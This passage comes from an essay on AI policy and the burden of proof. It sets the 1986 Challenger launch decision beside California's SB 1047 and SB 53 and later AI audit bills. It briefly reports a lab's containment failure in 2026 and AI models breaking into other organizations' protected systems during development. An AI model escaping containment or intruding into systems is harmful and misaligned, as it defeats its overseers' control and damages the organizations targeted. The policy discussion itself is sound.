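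OpenAI's staff and leaders had also just seen the danger firsthand when the company's containment failed. Anthropic changed its policy before any such failure. Karnofsky thought it better to revise the rule early and openly than to abandon it at the last moment, which would have taught other companies that they could discard such promises as soon as they became inconvenient. As a result, though, nobody knows what Anthropic would have done if the rule had applied.

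The events of August are only slight evidence against Karnofsky's prediction that no leading company would slow down significantly because of its own policy. OpenAI restricted its work on Astra as its framework required, but it restarted the largest run within weeks and planned to release the model soon afterwards. No company has yet reached a threshold for which it had no affordable safeguards and then stopped for as long as its own rules required.

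## Demanding proof of danger: the Challenger launch and California's AI bill

In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its work on Astra because it could not rule out a danger. In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger launched after engineers who feared a danger had failed to prove it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. In 2024, supporters of a California bill to regulate frontier AI faced a similar demand for evidence of harm, although the bill also required assurances from AI companies.

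### The night before the launch

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in sections, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. If hot gas got past both rings, it could destroy the shuttle. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had found damaged rings after several flights. The company believed that the second ring would seal if needed in the first 0.17 seconds after ignition, but had only a slight chance of sealing after 0.33 seconds.

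Cold rubber is stiff and slow to move into place. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared it to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. He feared that the first ring would take so long to seal that the second could no longer stop the leak. On the afternoon of 27 January, he and his colleagues learned that the temperature might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. No shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C).

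They discussed this with NASA by telephone that evening, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later took testimony from both sides. On the call, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. The main evidence came from a 53°F flight a year earlier, when gas had leaked past the first ring and left grease "jet black" along part of the joint. Someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also leaked. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had leaked much more. When NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and that he had been trying to get more data since October.

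George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but would not go against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. He also had results from two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, though in a test device rather than a real joint.

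Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept objecting. A senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company reversed its recommendation, calling the data inconclusive.

Lund explained afterwards that Thiokol had always had to convince NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening Thiokol had to prove that it was not ready, and he did not realize this until days later. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he told the commission. The physicist Richard Feynman, one of its members, pointed out that no such proof was possible. Five of the joints held even on the fatal flight, so a proof that the cold would make them all fail would have been wrong.

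### What the flight records showed

The engineers could have shown that a failure was unacceptably likely. The managers that night compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which had launched at 53 to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Presidential Commission found a clear pattern once it included the undamaged flights. O-rings had suffered damage on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about one in 300.

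In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used the records of 23 earlier flights to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic O-ring failure at 31°F, the launch temperature, was at least 13 per cent. Waiting for 60°F would have cut their minimum estimate to 2 per cent. These figures are uncertain because 31°F was far colder than at any earlier launch, which was also why Lund had been worried.

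A 13 per cent chance of disaster is a terrible risk, but it is not proof. Anyone who insisted on showing that failure was even more likely than not would still have launched. A better test compares the risk with the cost of avoiding it. If a precaution costs C and lowers the chance of a loss L by an amount p, it is worth taking when

p × L > C

Waiting for 60°F would have lowered the chance of losing the shuttle and its crew by about 11 percentage points, so waiting was worthwhile if that loss was more than about nine times as bad as a delay.

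Waiting would still have solved only part of the problem. At a 2 per cent risk per flight, the chance of at least one such disaster in 24 flights is about 38 per cent. The joint needed a better design, and Thiokol had been working on one since the previous summer.

Edward Tufte, an expert on displaying data, blamed the engineers for failing to clearly present the evidence they had. *Representation and Misrepresentation* objects that he judged them without being sure of his facts. A better chart might well have changed the outcome, but the engineers had only about six hours to prepare. If the managers had instead needed to prove the launch was safe, they would have had to explain why every cold flight had suffered damage.

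### A worry without numbers

NASA's engineers expected people to back their arguments with numbers. Others on the call shared Boisjoly's worry but kept quiet because they had no data to support it. One of them later said that without data, "the boss's opinion is better than mine".

In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains how the numerical evidence had come to support launching. She concluded that managers had followed the safety rules, though she had expected to find that they had broken them to keep to the schedule. When engineers first found O-ring damage, they analysed it and set a numerical limit on how much was acceptable. Each successful flight then became a reason to accept the next, and the engineers gradually tolerated more damage. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance". The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had helped write the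 earlier risk assessments.

By January 1986, years of calculations supported flying, while the case against it rested on some photographs and an engineer's judgement. A Columbia Magazine article about Vaughan also attributes the warning's failure to a lack of data. The burden of proof had shifted even before the night of the warning. A chief engineer told Vaughan that because a redesign would take money and time, anyone who wanted one had to show that the existing design was unsafe to fly.

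The commission put more blame on commercial pressure, concluding that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at NASA's urging to accommodate a major customer. Vaughan replies that the commission heard from only seven of the 15 working engineers on the call, and that all seven had opposed the launch. This casts some doubt on Boisjoly's recollection that no engineer had spoken in favour. The two explanations are compatible, since a customer can press a supplier more easily when the supplier has to prove danger.

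Thiokol's objections also never reached the people with the final say. The launch director and three other senior officials told the commission they had not known of them. Donald Kutyna, a general on the commission, said that if he had argued with Boeing for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot. A rule that engineers must report serious doubts upwards, proved or not, would have added almost no burden.

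### A short delay or a permanent rule

Letting every unproved worry stop a launch would cause frequent delays. According to Vaughan, more than 700 shuttle parts were in the same risk category as the boosters. If each had a one-in-1,000 chance of prompting a groundless objection on any given day, these objections would stop about half of all launches. NASA did listen to many warnings. It had delayed the previous shuttle seven times, and the same booster engineers had once obtained a two-month delay.

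The two sides were partly arguing about different delays. That evening, Thiokol first suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. Mulloy was thinking about a permanent limit of 53°F, which he said might prevent a launch until April. A permanent rule reasonably requires more evidence than a short delay, but NASA could have postponed one flight and used the time to find out whether it needed the rule.

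Gathering evidence is often the easiest precaution, but NASA declined to do it in 2003. In *NASA Revisited* (2006), Vaughan describes how a piece of foam struck the space shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for satellite photographs to assess the damage. Managers refused because they had already concluded, without adequate data, that repairs could wait until after landing. Columbia broke up on its way home. Photographs might not have saved the crew, but the managers' confidence kept the engineers from getting evidence that could have shown the managers were wrong.

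### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

In 2024, people debating California's AI bill SB 1047 disagreed over whether to demand proof of safety or proof of danger. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required safety plans for models costing more than $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage.

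The bill's first version exempted developers from many of its duties if they could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that a model had hazardous abilities. This rule-out standard, like the later statement on superintelligence, put the burden of proof on developers. By the summer, the bill required them to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of causing such a disaster.

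Supporters thought anyone building a potentially catastrophic technology should have good grounds for believing it was under control. They stressed that "reasonable assurance" did not mean certainty. Auditors use the same phrase for a high but not absolute level of confidence. Opponents replied that nobody could give such an assurance about a general-purpose model, because tests were immature and other people might modify the model after its release. They were especially worried because a developer who made a false statement to the state could be charged with perjury.

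Wiener amended the bill in August, partly in response to proposals from Anthropic. Developers would now have to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in American negligence law. The amendments also replaced the criminal penalty for false statements with a civil one, and mostly limited the state to seeking penalties after a model had caused harm or become an imminent threat. Anthropic had argued that the law should hold companies responsible for results instead of prescribing methods, because so little was known about which precautions worked.

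The difference between the two phrases matters most when nobody can tell whether a model is safe. Suppose a developer runs the best available tests and still thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its model could help someone cause a disaster. The earlier wording might require it to withhold the model, since it can hardly give an assurance that the risk is low. The later wording might let it release the model if a careful developer in its position would do the same. Reasonable care is easier to achieve because it concerns the developer's conduct, but it gives less protection if the whole industry is careless. Courts can find an entire industry negligent, but usually only after somebody has been harmed.

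After the changes, Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed it and said such rules should come from the federal government.

### The veto

Several members of Congress from California had urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject the bill. In a letter quoted by Casper and colleagues, they wrote that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wrote that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

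He also thought the bill might give the public a false sense of security by focusing on the largest models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. This objection did not demand proof of danger, and it turned out to have some merit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers soon began to improve models by using more computing power when the models answer questions, as well as during training. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 showed that the computing power needed to build a model of a given ability was falling. A law that used training cost to decide which models were dangerous would have needed revision within months.

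The demand for empirical evidence is harder to defend if it means evidence of past disasters, because a technology that causes its first catastrophe suddenly will have a good safety record until then. Casper and colleagues make the comparison with Challenger, which had flown nine times without disaster. They think this record helped lead people to neglect the warnings before its tenth flight.

Newsom did not demand a disaster as proof, however. He asked three experts to prepare a report, which explicitly rejected the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. The report argues that people can reliably predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without seeing one explode. It accepts evidence from simulations, deliberate attacks on models, and comparisons with other industries. Researchers at ExxonMobil, for example, predicted global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy long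 before its full effects appeared.

### Waiting for evidence that nobody has to collect

As the Bing Chat case showed, setting a high standard of evidence can prevent people from meeting it, because AI companies can withhold what they know. Casper and colleagues add that companies may also have reasons not to create evidence. Their paper quotes legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible defect could later help the other side in court.

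Their solution is to separate rules about what a developer may do from rules about how it works. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind of rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is the second. They accept that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but the less people know, the stronger the case for requiring information.

They list 15 rules of this kind, including registration of the most powerful models, reports of serious incidents, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and that the United States had fully adopted only one, which calls for a government institute to study AI.

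Bommasani and colleagues use tobacco as their main historical warning. Studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s, but the first American rule, a one-line warning on cigarette packets, came only in 1966. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the tobacco companies' own research had confirmed the harm while the companies publicly called for more studies. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

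Green knew from experience how an industry can misuse such a demand, but "always" is too strong. The tobacco case also differs from the AI debate because strong evidence of harm already existed, and the companies were hiding or disputing it. The case is therefore a stronger argument for making companies disclose what they know than for restricting a product whose dangers are still uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues add that they do not mean to suggest AI companies have the same motives.

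Casper and colleagues complain that five of the seventeen researchers who called for a high standard of evidence in 2024 had ties to companies that regulation might affect, and that the researchers' article did not disclose those ties. Readers should have known about them, but critics still need to answer the researchers' argument.

### Why costly rules need better evidence

The formula for the shuttle shows why it can be sensible to want stronger evidence for "highly committal policy", as the seventeen researchers did. Suppose a disclosure rule would do 1 unit of harm to society and prevent 20 units if a suspected danger is real. It is worth adopting if there is more than a 5 per cent chance that the danger is real. If a strict licensing system would do 30 units of harm and prevent 60, that chance must be above 50 per cent for the system to be worth adopting.

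But, as Price argues, the bar should be lower when the possible harm is greater. If the licensing system would prevent 3,000 units of harm, a 1 per cent chance is enough to justify it. This assumes the policy would help prevent the disaster, which is often the weaker part of the case. Good evidence that AI could help someone build a weapon does not show that a particular licensing system would stop them.

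A mistaken rule can also be hard to undo. Large companies may cope with heavy paperwork that drives their smaller competitors out of business, which gives them a reason to defend the rule. A rule that requires a useless test also takes safety staff away from better work, and if the government takes five years to discover its mistake, the work they could have done in that time is lost.

The effects of waiting can be just as hard to undo. Bommasani and colleagues use the early internet as an example. Its designers built it for a small, trusted community, and experts were warning about computer security by the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant only to count the machines on the network, but it spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. Many of the weaknesses remained because too much already depended on the original design. Early choices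 can last for decades, so there is reason both to act before bad designs become fixed and to be careful about the first law.

Casper and colleagues think the rules they propose would impose little burden, since major developers have already promised to do many of the things the rules require. They also answer the fear that disclosure would lead to stricter laws later. If it did, they argue, it would be because the information had persuaded lawmakers, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to achieve. This is a strong reply to people who sincerely want better evidence, but it is less reassuring to a company that expects lawmakers to overreact to a misleading incident report.

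### Disclosure before proof

Bommasani, who led the 2024 article on evidence-based policy, was also a lead writer of the California report, and four of his co-authors served as leaders or senior advisers on it. The report, published in June 2025, takes no position on particular bills, but its recommendations are similar to those of Casper and colleagues. They include public information about safety practices, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents. The report describes these as ways of generating evidence.

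The evidence had also changed. In the nine months since the veto, one OpenAI model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test, and the company said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had entered the grey zone over biological weapons. Newsom's supporters could reasonably say that better evidence had arrived without SB 1047, but companies had published much of it voluntarily.

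In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to follow them. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

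SB 53 doesn't require developers to give an assurance that their models are safe, or the state to show that the models are dangerous, the two demands that caused so much trouble in 2024. If a model does something alarming, people outside the company are more likely to find out in time to act.

However, a company with a poor safety plan can comply by publishing the plan and following it, so the law would not necessarily stop a dangerous model. An incident report also comes too late if the first incident is a catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues warn that transparency is not enough without independent checks, because tobacco companies misled the public even after the evidence was available. Weak disclosure rules can also hinder stronger regulation. The tobacco industry lobbied for the one-line warning in place of a stronger one, and weaker federal rules then overrode states' efforts.

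### California's bills of 2026

By 9 September 2026, California's legislature had passed two bills on independent checks of AI. SB 813 would create a process for approving independent organizations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors. Both were then on their way to the governor. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, announced the company's support for them in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He also endorsed SB 1119, which would protect children who use companion chatbots, and AB 1864, which would require companies that make synthetic genes to follow federal screening standards.

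AB 1864 is a partial measure that doesn't require anyone to settle how dangerous AI is. Screening can make it harder to obtain the genetic material for a weapon, whether the instructions came from a chatbot or a textbook. Companies can start screening now because it requires much less than the proof of safety that Tegmark and Omohundro wanted for DNA synthesis machines.

Lehane says OpenAI now supports some bills it had not previously endorsed because of the recent jump in AI abilities. He also calls for companies to promptly report when their models break into another organization's protected systems during development. OpenAI learned about such dangers by running its own models. Lawmakers could not have cited those incidents in 2024, and without a reporting requirement, they would still depend on companies to disclose future ones voluntarily.
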